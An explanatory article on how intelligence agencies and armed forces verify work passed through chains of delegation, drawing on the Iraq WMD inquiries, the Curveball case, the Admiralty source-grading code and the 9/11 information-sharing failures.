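# How intelligence agencies and militaries verify work passed through chains of delegation

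## How work is delegated and where errors enter

In intelligence agencies and armed forces, the decision-maker (the president, minister or commander at the top) acts on work that other people have done, often several levels below and often in secret, and relies on still more people to carry out the decision. A link is any person, office or system that receives work, does something to it and passes it on. One chain of links carries information up to the decision-maker, and another carries orders down. Verification means trying to find out whether the work at some point on a chain deserves trust, without redoing all of it.

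Much of what the public knows about how delegated intelligence work goes wrong comes from the assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment of one question, which judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons and programmes and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. British and American inquiries then examined the secret files. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) and the WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq (2005) describe in unusual detail the links in the chain and what happened between them.

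### From source to decision-maker

The upward chain starts with a collector, who may be a case officer meeting a human source or a technician intercepting radio traffic. The collector writes a raw report, which contains information from a single source that analysts have not yet weighed against anything else. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides intelligence work into six steps (planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation). Outsiders tend to forget processing, in which translators, codebreakers and editors handle the material before any analyst sees it. They put a human source's account into a form that analysts can follow, which is necessary but can also alter the account.

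An analyst then compares many raw reports and writes finished intelligence, an assessment that draws on all of them to address a decision-maker's question. A reviewer in the same office checks the draft. Other offices or agencies then read it and agree, amend it or object, a step called coordination. Finally, a briefer delivers it. The best-known American product of this kind is the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning. Some finished products skip some of these steps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* distinguishes products that one agency makes alone from those it coordinates with others, and products based on one type of collection from "all-source" products. Two products on the same subject may therefore have received very different amounts of scrutiny.

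Britain uses a similar chain. About 30 officials in the Assessments Staff, on loan from other departments, draft the central assessments, and subject experts argue over the drafts. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which includes the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior policy officials, agrees on the final text. The agencies also send individual reports straight to departments, so a minister can see a raw report before anyone has put it in context.

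Diagrams of this process show fewer links than there are. A human source's report is nearly always second-hand by the time it is written down, because a case officer has interpreted what the informant said, sometimes from another language. It may be third- or fourth-hand if the informant was repeating what a friend said. The Butler Review noted that when the subject is something like nuclear weapon design, a misunderstanding can enter wherever someone in the chain does not know the field. The review also said that the process needs "a well-briefed and educated readership" as well as effective collection, analysis and assessment, which makes the decision-maker another link that can fail.

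### From decision to action

Orders travel in the opposite direction, down the chain. A commander decides what to achieve, and the staff (the officers who handle intelligence, supply, movement and other functions) turn that decision into a plan. Each level of subordinate headquarters turns the plan it receives into orders for the level below, until a crew or a platoon acts on them. That unit then reports what happened back up the chain, and its report has all the weaknesses of any other report passed upward.

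U.S. Army doctrine of 2012 divided this work into planning, preparing, executing and assessing. It also asked commanders to state the purpose of an operation and leave most decisions about how to achieve it to their subordinates. The Army calls this approach mission command, and later used the term as the title of a manual, *Mission Command* (2019). The approach makes verification harder, because it is easier to check whether a unit completed twenty prescribed steps than whether a subordinate understood the purpose.

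Planning errors also grow as work passes down the chain. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warned that mistakes made early in the staff's standard planning method become "increasingly problematic as planning continues". For example, if a staff officer misjudges the depth of a river, the error affects the choice of route, the timetable based on that route, and the fuel truck positions based on that timetable. By the time a driver reaches the river, three more plans depend on the wrong depth, all made by people who never looked at the river themselves.

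### Why the person at the top cannot redo the work

A decision-maker with enough time to check delegated work would still face two other obstacles. One is a lack of expertise. During the Second World War, British intelligence had pictures of the German V-2 on its test stand and asked the country's main rocket expert about them. He said that the object could not possibly be a rocket. He knew about solid-fuel rockets, and a solid-fuel rocket of that size was impracticable at the time, but the Germans had built a liquid-fuelled one, and Britain had no experts on those. Consulting the leading specialist was the right procedure, but nobody in the chain knew enough to see that he specialised in a different kind of rocket.

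The other obstacle is access, because agencies hide the identity of their sources, for good reason. The Butler Review therefore accepted that in general only the agency that collected a report can validate the line of people behind it, which leaves ministers and most analysts unable to do so. The committee also thought that the protective handling of intelligence lends it a "mystique of omniscience", when in fact it can be incomplete in ways that no reader could detect. Readers can usually find a gap in a newspaper story by comparing it with other newspapers, but a government whose only information is secret reporting may have nothing to compare it with.

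Some answers cannot be checked in advance. The size of an enemy's army is a secret, meaning that somebody knows it and a good enough spy could steal it. The committee used the term "mystery" for a question such as how a leader would react to an ultimatum that no one has sent yet, which no amount of collection can settle. An estimate can only offer judgment on a mystery, so the reader needs to know which kind of question the writer was answering.

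So the decision-maker also delegates the checking. This solves less than it seems to, because the decision-maker cannot redo the checker's work either.

### Lost, altered or never checked

Errors between links in the chain take three forms. Information may not arrive in time, as when a guard's report of forty tanks at the border waits in a translator's queue until the day after the tanks cross. Its meaning may change as people pass it on. For example, a source says that a plant could make nerve gas, the analyst writes that it can, and the briefer tells the minister that it does. Finally, people at each link may rely on those at another to do the checking. A collector may release a doubtful report because analysts will weigh it, while the analysts trust it because the collector released it.

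US intelligence on Iraq included cases of all three. Almost everything the US agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who was making it up. Serious doubts about him surfaced inside the agencies after the October 2002 estimate and before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. According to the WMD Commission, those doubts never reached Powell, even though he was trying to remove weak material from his speech at the time. The speech also included information from another source, whom officials had formally discredited as a fabricator almost a year earlier. The agencies had a system for passing reports along but no uniform rule requiring anyone to recall a report once its source proved false, so retractions did not travel as reliably as the reports themselves.

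Changes of meaning are harder to spot than missing reports because the recipient gets something that looks complete. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons that drew on Joint Intelligence Committee assessments. *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), The Independent's edited version of Butler's conclusions, states that the drafters took care not to go beyond the committee's judgments but dropped its warnings about how little intelligence supported them. The dossier omitted the assessments' point that certain aluminium tubes would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used in a uranium centrifuge. Both the assessment and the dossier included a report that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes, without specifying whether it meant battlefield munitions, for which the figure was unremarkable, or missiles, for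 which it would have been startling.

American analysts did something similar with one another's work. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that they built new assessments on old ones without carrying the old uncertainties forward, which the committee called "layering". PBS's *intelligence failures background report* quoted 2004 remarks in which John McLaughlin of the CIA regretted that the short summary at the front of the Iraq estimate had lacked sufficient caveats. The full text spelled out the doubts and dissents, but not every reader had got that far. In all of these cases the text became more certain as it was passed on, probably because people at each link shorten what they receive, and qualifications are the easiest thing to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them.

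Errors are hardest to detect afterward when each office assumes that another has checked a report, because the file shows the same approvals whether or not anyone tested it. The Defense Department's collectors never properly vetted Curveball, yet CIA analysts relied on his reports. Misplaced trust in colleagues was only part of that failure, since the WMD Commission mainly faulted the analysts for accepting his stories because they matched what they already believed. A clearer example came in the month before the 9/11 attacks, when the CIA told President Bush about 70 FBI investigations related to al Qaeda. According to "Foresight—and Hindsight," a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the CIA had simply repeated the FBI's own figure, and no one had checked it.

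### What the length of a chain costs

Suppose a piece of work passes through five links, and each handles it correctly 95% of the time. If the links err independently, the chance that all five get it right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

If work passes through five links and each handles it correctly 95% of the time, nearly a quarter of what reaches the top contains an error. With ten links, about 40% does. For 95% of the work to pass through five links without error, each link would have to be right about 99% of the time. The 95% rate for each link is an illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation leaves out errors that later links notice and fix. Still, it shows why a decision-maker can have excellent staff at every level and receive a good deal of flawed work.

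A reviewer at each link who catches four errors in five would cut the error rate per link from 5% to 1%, and raise the chance of work passing through the whole chain without an error from 77% to 95%. If each link had a second reviewer of the same skill, and the two reviewers' oversights were independent, only one error in 25 would get past both, and the chance for the whole chain would rise to 99%.

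Usually, though, both reviewers read the same file, and some errors leave no trace in it. For example, a source may have invented a story, and the file contains only the story. Suppose 15 of every 100 errors are like this. One reviewer misses those 15, plus 5 of the other 85 through inattention, which gives the 20 misses in 100 already assumed. A second reviewer will catch nearly all of the 5 but none of the 15, and ten more readers of the same file wouldn't catch those 15 either. About 15 errors in 100 therefore survive both reviewers, compared with 4 if their oversights were unrelated, and the chain ends up at 96% instead of 99%.

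Overlapping mistakes do less harm in the chain itself, where a report comes out right only if every link handles it correctly. If all five links tend to fail on the same few difficult reports, more of the others get through without error, and the share that comes out right rises above the 77% expected from independent mistakes. Overlap does more harm to a pair of checkers, because the pair fails only when both miss the same error.

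Counting sources can lead to the same error. The Butler Review gives a hypothetical example in which a human source reports that a factory has started work and a satellite image shows trucks moving around it. If the informant inferred that the factory was working from seeing the trucks, both reports rest on the same observation and don't confirm each other. Repetition over time can also create a false impression of confirmation. The WMD Commission found that a "daily drumbeat" of items in the President's Daily Brief made confirmation seem to mount even when every item came from one source. An adversary can create this impression deliberately, as the Allies did before D-Day by feeding the German high command many consistent signs of a landing in the wrong place.

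One source can still be enough, and Butler's committee rejected outright the idea that it never is. A single photograph of missiles on their launchers with a division in the field outweighs any number of agents' reports that the division has none, and Allied commanders in the Second World War rerouted convoys on the strength of one decrypted message. The reliability of a claim depends on how many separate routes connect it to the fact and how good each route is.

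Checkers who use separate evidence may still miss the same error if they share an assumption. By 2002 most US analysts presumed that Iraq was hiding weapons. The aluminium tubes matched, in dimensions and material, tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts dismissed this as a cover story. An extra reviewer with the same presumption would have added very little, whatever evidence was in the file.

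### Four kinds of check

People can check work in either chain in four ways: by inspecting the evidence, inspecting the reasoning, obtaining an independent second answer, or comparing the work with what later happened.

Inspecting the evidence means going back along the chain towards the source. For a human source, the Butler Review said to ask whether everyone along the line quoted him accurately, whether he could have known what he claimed to know, what he wanted in return, and whether an opponent controlled him. It said people outside the operation should ask these questions, because the officers who recruited a source have an interest in his being good. On the downward chain, the equivalent is to look again at the photograph behind a target, or at the river. Of the four checks, only this one reliably finds the 15 errors that don't show in the file, but secrecy restricts it the most.

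A reader with no access to the source can still inspect the reasoning. US analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards that the director of national intelligence reapproved in 2023. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's summary, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments. Someone who knows nothing about centrifuges can check whether a paper does these things. But a well-argued paper claiming that Curveball's mobile laboratories existed would have met most of these standards, even though the claim was false.

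An independent second answer comes from people who work on the same question without seeing the first answer, ideally with different evidence and training. It takes roughly as much work as the original, so agencies have to save it for questions that justify the effort. They can also run out of suitable people. A second British rocket expert, for example, would have made the same mistake about the V-2.

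Comparing intelligence with later events is the check that depends least on opinion. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship called the *BBC China* to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The cargo confirmed years of British and American reporting on the supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. This check comes too late to inform the decision at hand, except when, as in that case, the decision is to carry out an inspection that itself tests the intelligence. Outcomes also mislead when there are few of them, since careful analysts are sometimes wrong and careless ones sometimes right. The WMD Commission faulted the agencies for failing to tell anyone how little evidence they had that Iraq had kept its weapons, not for suspecting that it had, which was reasonable given Iraq's record. They would have deserved that criticism even if the weapons had been found.

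## Checking the source behind a report

When the evidence is a person's word, checking it means vetting the source. Collectors, who deal with the source or with the foreign service that runs him, share this work with analysts. An analyst can judge whether a story is consistent, technically possible and in keeping with the access the source claims. Finding out whether he has that access usually takes someone who can question him or the people who know him.

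### The steps of vetting

Vetting starts with whether the source had access to what he reports. A man who says he worked in a secret laboratory should have had an employer, colleagues and a reason to be in the country at the time, and collectors can check all of these without taking his word for it. They then look at how often his earlier reports proved right, but a new source has no such record, however convincing he sounds.

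A source's motive may be money, revenge or a residence permit. None of these means he is lying, but each gives collectors something to watch for, such as reports that improve whenever he needs a favour. They must also consider whether an opposing intelligence service controls the source or is feeding him false material that he passes on in good faith.

The next step is to corroborate the claim itself. If an informant says a building houses a weapons laboratory, a photograph of the building shows only that he has seen it or talked to someone who has.

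The last step, recall, applies when a source proves false. The known fabricator whose claims reached Colin Powell's UN speech was introduced to US defence officials by an Iraqi exile group in early 2002. He said that Iraq had decided to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. By May the officials had issued a notice calling him a fabricator, but nobody attached it to his report, and from July analysts were using the report again. An analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from him, which was not always clear from the text. A defence official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the speech without realising that some of the material came from the fabricator.

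The officials responsible later began reissuing such reports with the warning attached. In 2005, however, the US agencies still had no system for tracing which finished papers had used which sources, so when they withdrew a false report, they could not find everything that had been based on it.

### Grading the source and the information

Many armed forces and intelligence agencies sum up their view of a raw report in a two-character grade. British naval intelligence devised the system during the Second World War, so people call it the Admiralty code, or the NATO system after its best-known user. The letter describes the source's reliability, and the number describes the credibility of this particular piece of information. The US Army used these labels in the 1970s, and NATO's current wording differs only slightly:

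| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

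An F or a 6 means that the grader doesn't have enough information to judge, which is different from a bad grade. Military manuals tell graders to choose the letter and the number independently, because a good source can repeat a rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

Most users do not treat a report's reliability and accuracy ratings as independent. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing a course for intelligence officers. The captains saw one rating and estimated the chance of each possible value for the other. Ten of them (27%) treated the two ratings as unrelated. The other 27 expected the ratings to match. For example, they thought a report from a source rated C for reliability would most likely be rated 3 for accuracy.

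That expectation is reasonable, since reliable sources do tell the truth more often. But if graders copy one half of the grade from the other, the grade reflects only one judgment, though it appears to reflect two. This seems to happen often. Samet cites an Army field exercise that Baker and colleagues studied in 1968, in which 87% of the grades were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74% of all grades were B2. B2 is a safe choice because it lets graders recommend a report without vouching for it, but it doesn't help readers sort reports when three-quarters of them have it.

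The captains also disagreed about what the labels meant. They ranked the combined grades in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains, but gave them very different probabilities. Their estimates of the chance that a report from a "not usually reliable" (D) source was true ran from 15% to 70%. At least one captain gave a "completely reliable" (A) source only 65%, so a D from one captain could mean a higher chance of truth than an A from another.

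When the two halves of a grade conflicted, the captains mostly went by the number. On average they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) about a 75% chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) about 38%. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found a less clear pattern among 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. When asked how accurate the information was likely to be, the analysts also preferred E1 to A5, but they showed no preference between milder mismatches such as A3 and C1. When asked how trustworthy the same information was, they preferred the grade with the better source every time. A comparison group of 175 members of the public answered in much the same way, so whatever training the analysts had received did not lead them to read the code much differently.

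Participants in both studies judged grades with little or no real reporting attached. The results therefore show how people read the code, but not how often it misleads an office that has the full report and knows the source's history.

### Counting one source twice

A grade of 1 requires confirmation by other sources. Circular reporting can undermine this check, because one person's claim reaches the reader by several routes and so appears to come from several sources. For example, an informant may tell two intelligence services the same story, and both may pass it to a third without naming him.

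Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that a factory does or does not make nerve gas. An informant says that it does. If the claim is true, he would certainly say so. If it is false, there is still a one-in-three chance that he would, through error or dishonesty. His report is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, which moves the odds from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second informant, equally reliable and unconnected with the first, multiplies the odds by three again:

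1 × 3 × 3 = 9, so the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%.

If the second report also comes from the first informant, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because whatever led him to tell the story once would lead him to tell it again. The minister who believes there are two informants thinks the chance of error is one in ten when it is one in four. If two informants relied on the same rumour, the chance of error would be somewhere in between.

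On these assumptions, a hundred reports from the same man would still leave the minister 75% sure of the story. If vetting the man cut the chance of his telling it falsely from one in three to one in twenty, the odds that it was true would rise to 20 to 1, or about 95%. That is a bigger gain than a second, unvetted informant would provide.

### Curveball's route to the United Nations

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, supplied almost exactly that many reports. He was the informant behind the American claims about mobile biological weapons plants. The WMD Commission, often called the Silberman-Robb commission, traced his story link by link in its 2005 report, though the published text does not name the German service.

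German intelligence officers questioned him and shared the results with the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The Germans would not let American officials interview him, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. The service sent out nearly 100 reports based on the German material between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for deciding whether to believe the source.

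CIA weapons analysts examined Curveball's story and found it detailed and technically sound. American contractors confirmed that the plant he described would work, but this showed only that such a plant could exist, not that Iraq had one. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. The analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They could have used the same reasoning to dismiss almost any photograph that contradicted him.

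The commission describes only one meeting between Curveball and an American before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA's operations directorate, which runs human sources, met him to look for medical signs of the germ weapons accident he claimed to have been in. The result was inconclusive, but the employee noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. The employee passed these concerns on informally at the time, and they reached supervisors in the directorate by email on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech.

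Other warnings had arrived by then. In early 2001 the Germans reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. CIA weapons analysts knew of both warnings but continued to trust his reports.

The bluntest warning came over lunch in the early autumn of 2002, around the time the Iraq estimate went to press. The chief of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans asked a German representative for access to Curveball. By the chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny this if asked officially. The chief recalled passing this on to superiors, staff and the weapons analysts, but didn't think it very important,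 assuming the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

On 19 December one of the division's officers argued the point with a CIA weapons analyst, in front of an assistant to John McLaughlin, the agency's deputy director. The officer said that nobody had vetted Curveball properly, that his reporting had dropped off once he was allowed to stay in Germany, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to certain places. The analyst replied that the reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant considered the analyst the authority on the case and wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The officer also recalled taking these doubts to James Pavitt, the head of operations, and being told that judging Curveball was the analysts' job. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but told the commission that he would have agreed with that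 answer.

The accounts conflict most about the last two weeks. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's office in Germany reported that the Germans had been unable to verify Curveball's information. The division chief recalled cutting the information from a draft of Powell's speech and warning McLaughlin in person that the source might be a fabricator. McLaughlin remembered no such warning, but did remember the weapons analyst assuring him that the reporting was sound. The chief also recalled mentioning the problem by telephone to George Tenet, the CIA director, the night before the speech, but Tenet denied this. On 5 February Powell presented the claims about mobile plants to the Security Council.

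The doubts about Curveball never reached Powell, but the commission concluded that they did reach McLaughlin in some form, though perhaps without the detail that junior officials had heard. It noticed that the criticism became milder as officials wrote it down and sent it upward. The defence collectors and, later, the CIA's head of operations had also left the checking to analysts, who had never met Curveball and could judge only whether his story was plausible.

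After the war, basic checks discredited Curveball's account. Former supervisors, friends and relatives told investigators that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed the accident. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

### What an assessment must disclose

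Readers of the October 2002 estimate could hardly have seen how much depended on Curveball. It attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Apart from the exile group's fabricator, these were Curveball, who had supplied about 100 reports, and two others, who had supplied one each. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant that his information was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think it meant that the man himself was reliable. An Admiralty grade separates these judgements by using a number for the information and a letter for the source. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, he also influenced assessments of subjects he claimed no inside knowledge of. Some chemical weapons analysts, for example, became more confident that Iraq had a hidden chemical programme because they believed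 his account of a biological one.

US agencies now have rules about such descriptions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued Intelligence Community Directive 206 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. The current version, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a particular judgment depends on a source. The note identifies who produced the report, when, and how an authorised reader can retrieve it. It should cite the most original usable source, which makes readers less likely to mistake three papers quoting one report for three pieces of evidence.

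When a source's quality matters to a judgment, analysts must also include a source descriptor, which briefly explains the source's strengths or weaknesses. It can cover access, motive, possible bias, the age of the information, possible deception and whether anyone has validated the source. Analysts must take the description of a secret source from the original report, and they must indicate and explain any substantial change. The first of the nine tradecraft standards in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) refers analysts to these rules.

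The source summary statement is the part of the directive that would have helped most in 2002, but ODNI "strongly" encourages it without requiring it. The statement describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and which truly corroborate or contradict one another. Readers of an honest statement about the mobile plants would have learned that nearly everything came from one man whom the US agencies could not question.

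### Protecting the source

Intelligence officers have a serious objection to fuller disclosure. If a report describes what was said in a meeting of four people, a note that the source has "direct access" may be enough to identify him. CIA officers warned before the speech that Curveball's family in Iraq would be killed if he was exposed. The Germans allowed public use of his information only if nobody attributed it to them, and a foreign service may stop sharing if its terms are broken.

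The directive lets analysts omit a report's title or other details from an endnote, and change or remove source descriptions in less secret copies. Agencies also remove sourcing before public release. Even so, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), which covers versions written for wider distribution, directs agencies to follow the sourcing rules while protecting sources.

The Iraq estimate withheld much more about its source than secrecy justified. Powell needed to know that most of the reports came from one person, that US intelligence had been refused access to him, and that officers who dealt with his handlers had doubts. He could have been told all this without Curveball's name, address or country of residence, and Iraq could have learned very little from it about who Curveball was. Where even a vague description would expose a source, the reader has to rely on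 someone who knows the source's identity, preferably someone with no stake in the source's success. The reader should at least learn whether that person has checked the source.

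## Deciding who may see what

Besides hiding the identity of their sources, agencies limit who may read a report, who may pass it on and who may know that an operation exists. These limits protect secrets, but they also determine who can notice a mistake, and the people who set them rarely consider this.

### The rules of access

In the United States, an official first needs a security clearance to see classified information, which an agency grants after investigating the person's background. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much harm a disclosure could do. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but they must also need the particular information for their work. This requirement is called "need to know", and whoever holds the information usually decides whether it is met.

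Agencies put their most sensitive material into compartments, each open only to people named on its access list. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who isn't on the list may not even know the compartment exists. Under another rule, called originator control, a recipient who thinks a colleague elsewhere should see a report must first get permission from the agency that produced it.

These rules limit what one traitor can give away. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for Moscow in 1985, could betray many of the agency's Soviet sources because his job gave him access to their files. The Soviet authorities executed several of those sources. The rules also protect methods, since an enemy who learns that someone is reading his messages will change the code. Originator control reassures foreign services that share intelligence on conditions, as the Germans did with Curveball's reports.

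The cost is that facts which mean little separately may never reach the same person. Suppose 1,000 analysts work on terrorism, and each fact goes to 100 of them, picked without regard to who has seen the others. The average number of analysts who see both facts in any given pair is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.

On average, only one analyst will see any given set of three facts, and if a plot becomes visible only from four, usually nobody will have them all. Real access lists are less random than this and overlap most among directors and their deputies, who could see nearly everything but have time to read very little of it.

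### A plan without outside reviewers

Secrecy can keep reviewers from seeing a military plan, just as it can with an estimate. In April 1980 US forces tried to rescue the American hostages held in Tehran. Eight helicopters set out for a refuelling site in the desert, and the plan required six to continue from there. Two never arrived and a third broke down, so the commanders called off the mission. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane, killing eight servicemen.

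Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway reviewed the operation that summer. They found that the planners had, in effect, reviewed their own work. No qualified outsider below the Joint Chiefs of Staff had tested the plan, and the Chiefs had considered it largely without the staffs who would normally look for its faults. The officers thought that planners under fewer constraints would have asked for at least ten helicopters.

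Secrecy had also separated the weather forecasters from the pilots. The forecasters knew the helicopters might meet clouds of suspended dust, but they did not brief the pilots directly, and the pilots flew into the dust without expecting it. One pilot turned back after some of his instruments failed. He did not know that the air was clear at the refuelling site, and the group believed he would probably have continued if he had known. His helicopter would have given the force the six it needed.

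The group still considered secrecy essential to the operation. It recommended a permanent panel of experienced officers, cleared in advance, to review such plans. Giving a few more people access would have added little risk of a leak, and one of them might have asked how often that type of helicopter broke down.

### How the CIA lost two men in Bangkok

Investigators have closely studied decisions about who could see intelligence on Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission (2004) traced what officials knew about them from late 1999, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that members of "an operational cadre" would soon travel to Kuala Lumpur. The NSA had the first names Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Its database contained enough to work out Nawaf's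 surname, but its analysts waited for other agencies to request such searches, and none did. With the surname, State Department officials could have found that Hazmi had a US visa.

By 5 January 2000, CIA officers knew Khalid's full name and that his passport contained a US visa. CIA headquarters told its offices by cable that the FBI had copies of his travel documents, but the weight of the evidence is against that claim, according to *Three 9/11 Hijackers*, a 2004 staff statement by the 9/11 Commission.

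Some FBI employees did know about the visa. CBS News reported an official finding that four FBI agents assigned to the CIA's al Qaeda unit had access to the cables that day. One of them wrote up the information for the FBI but never got the permission he or she needed from the unit's deputy chief to send it. Everyone involved later said they remembered nothing about the draft.

Nobody had given the FBI staff at the CIA the job of passing the information to the FBI. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), the two agencies had no written agreement on what these staff were supposed to do. CIA employees believed that at least one of them was there to make sure information reached the FBI, but the FBI staff did not think so and did not search CIA cables for that purpose.

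The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, heard about the Kuala Lumpur meeting in briefings on 5 and 6 January. The CIA promised to tell the FBI about anything in the case that concerned the bureau. It did not tell the FBI about a visa for the United States, though the visa plainly concerned the bureau.

On 8 January Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok, and CIA officers there learned of the trip too late to follow them. On 12 January the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, perhaps without knowing that the men had left. The next day American officials in Bangkok reported losing the trail. On 14 January the unit head told superiors that officials were still tracking the men, who had now dispersed to various countries. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone was tracking them. Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles on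 15 January.

The unit's daily updates usually reached George Tenet, the CIA director, and the president's national security adviser. Compartment rules did not keep these readers from the underlying cables. But a busy reader who is told that surveillance is continuing has no reason to ask for them. If a superior had asked when anyone last saw the men, the answer would have shown that the surveillance had collapsed.

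In early March American officials in Bangkok reported by cable that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Several people in the al Qaeda unit opened the cable, but the officer who had handled the case had moved to other work, and nobody acted on it. No one outside the CIA's Counterterrorist Center learned of the flight, and the CIA did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists.

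### Three people with photographs

A new lead on Mihdhar emerged in January 2001, while the CIA and FBI were investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, which had killed 17 American sailors in Yemen. A source the agencies shared looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and said he was 90% certain that it showed Khallad, a senior al Qaeda member who had helped direct the bombing. If he was right, Mihdhar had met a man behind the attack. But the source spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer at the interviews usually didn't translate for the FBI agent working with him, though the two were friends. The CIA recorded the identification only in internal cables that the agent could not see.

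The FBI agent wrongly believed that the CIA reports he received contained everything the source had said. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that other experienced FBI agents also misunderstood how the CIA reported its information. People can't ask for a document they don't know exists, so a rule that makes them ask for what they need can fail even when nobody refuses a request.

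In May a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "John", reviewed the old cables, which mentioned Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. He was concentrating on Malaysia, so he did not raise with his FBI counterpart the possibility that the men were in the United States.

On 11 June three officials went to New York to show photographs from Kuala Lumpur to the FBI agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. One of the officials, an FBI analyst called "Jane" in the Commission's account, had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The agents knew of the facility from their work on the 1998 bombings of US embassies in Africa. But the NSA had marked the reports as not to be shared with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, so Jane did not mention the link.

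"Dave", a CIA analyst, knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. The agents asked why someone had been following these men and where the other photographs were. Dave volunteered nothing and later explained that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he knew the answers. The third visitor, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, had not yet looked into the case. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

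### The wall

The NSA's marking was part of what officials called "the wall", a set of barriers between intelligence work and criminal investigations. A 1978 law let a special court approve surveillance of foreign agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant required. Justice Department officials feared that judges would object if prosecutors used this law to get around that requirement, so in 1995 the attorney general issued procedures for passing intelligence from this surveillance to prosecutors.

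The procedures allowed much more sharing than took place. They required officials to share relevant intelligence with prosecutors, within limits, and did not cover sharing between FBI agents. But the office that handled applications to the court made itself the gatekeeper, and an FBI deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Many agents came to believe that criminal investigators could not receive any intelligence.

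That belief shaped the last search for Mihdhar. "Mary", the FBI analyst who had attended the June meeting without knowing the case, began reviewing the old cables in her free time at John's request. She found the cable about Mihdhar's visa on 24 July and the one about Hazmi's flight on 21 August. On 22 August immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July. Both men were on the watchlist two days later.

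Jane asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar, but she marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. One of the *Cole* agents wanted to help, but she told him that the wall barred criminal investigators from taking part and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He asked her to get a legal opinion. When she reported back that only intelligence agents could take part, he replied that "someday someone will die".

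He was allowed to help, because the NSA had approved passing its information to him and he could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the existing *Cole* investigation. Instead the office gave the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and who sent a request to Los Angeles on 11 September.

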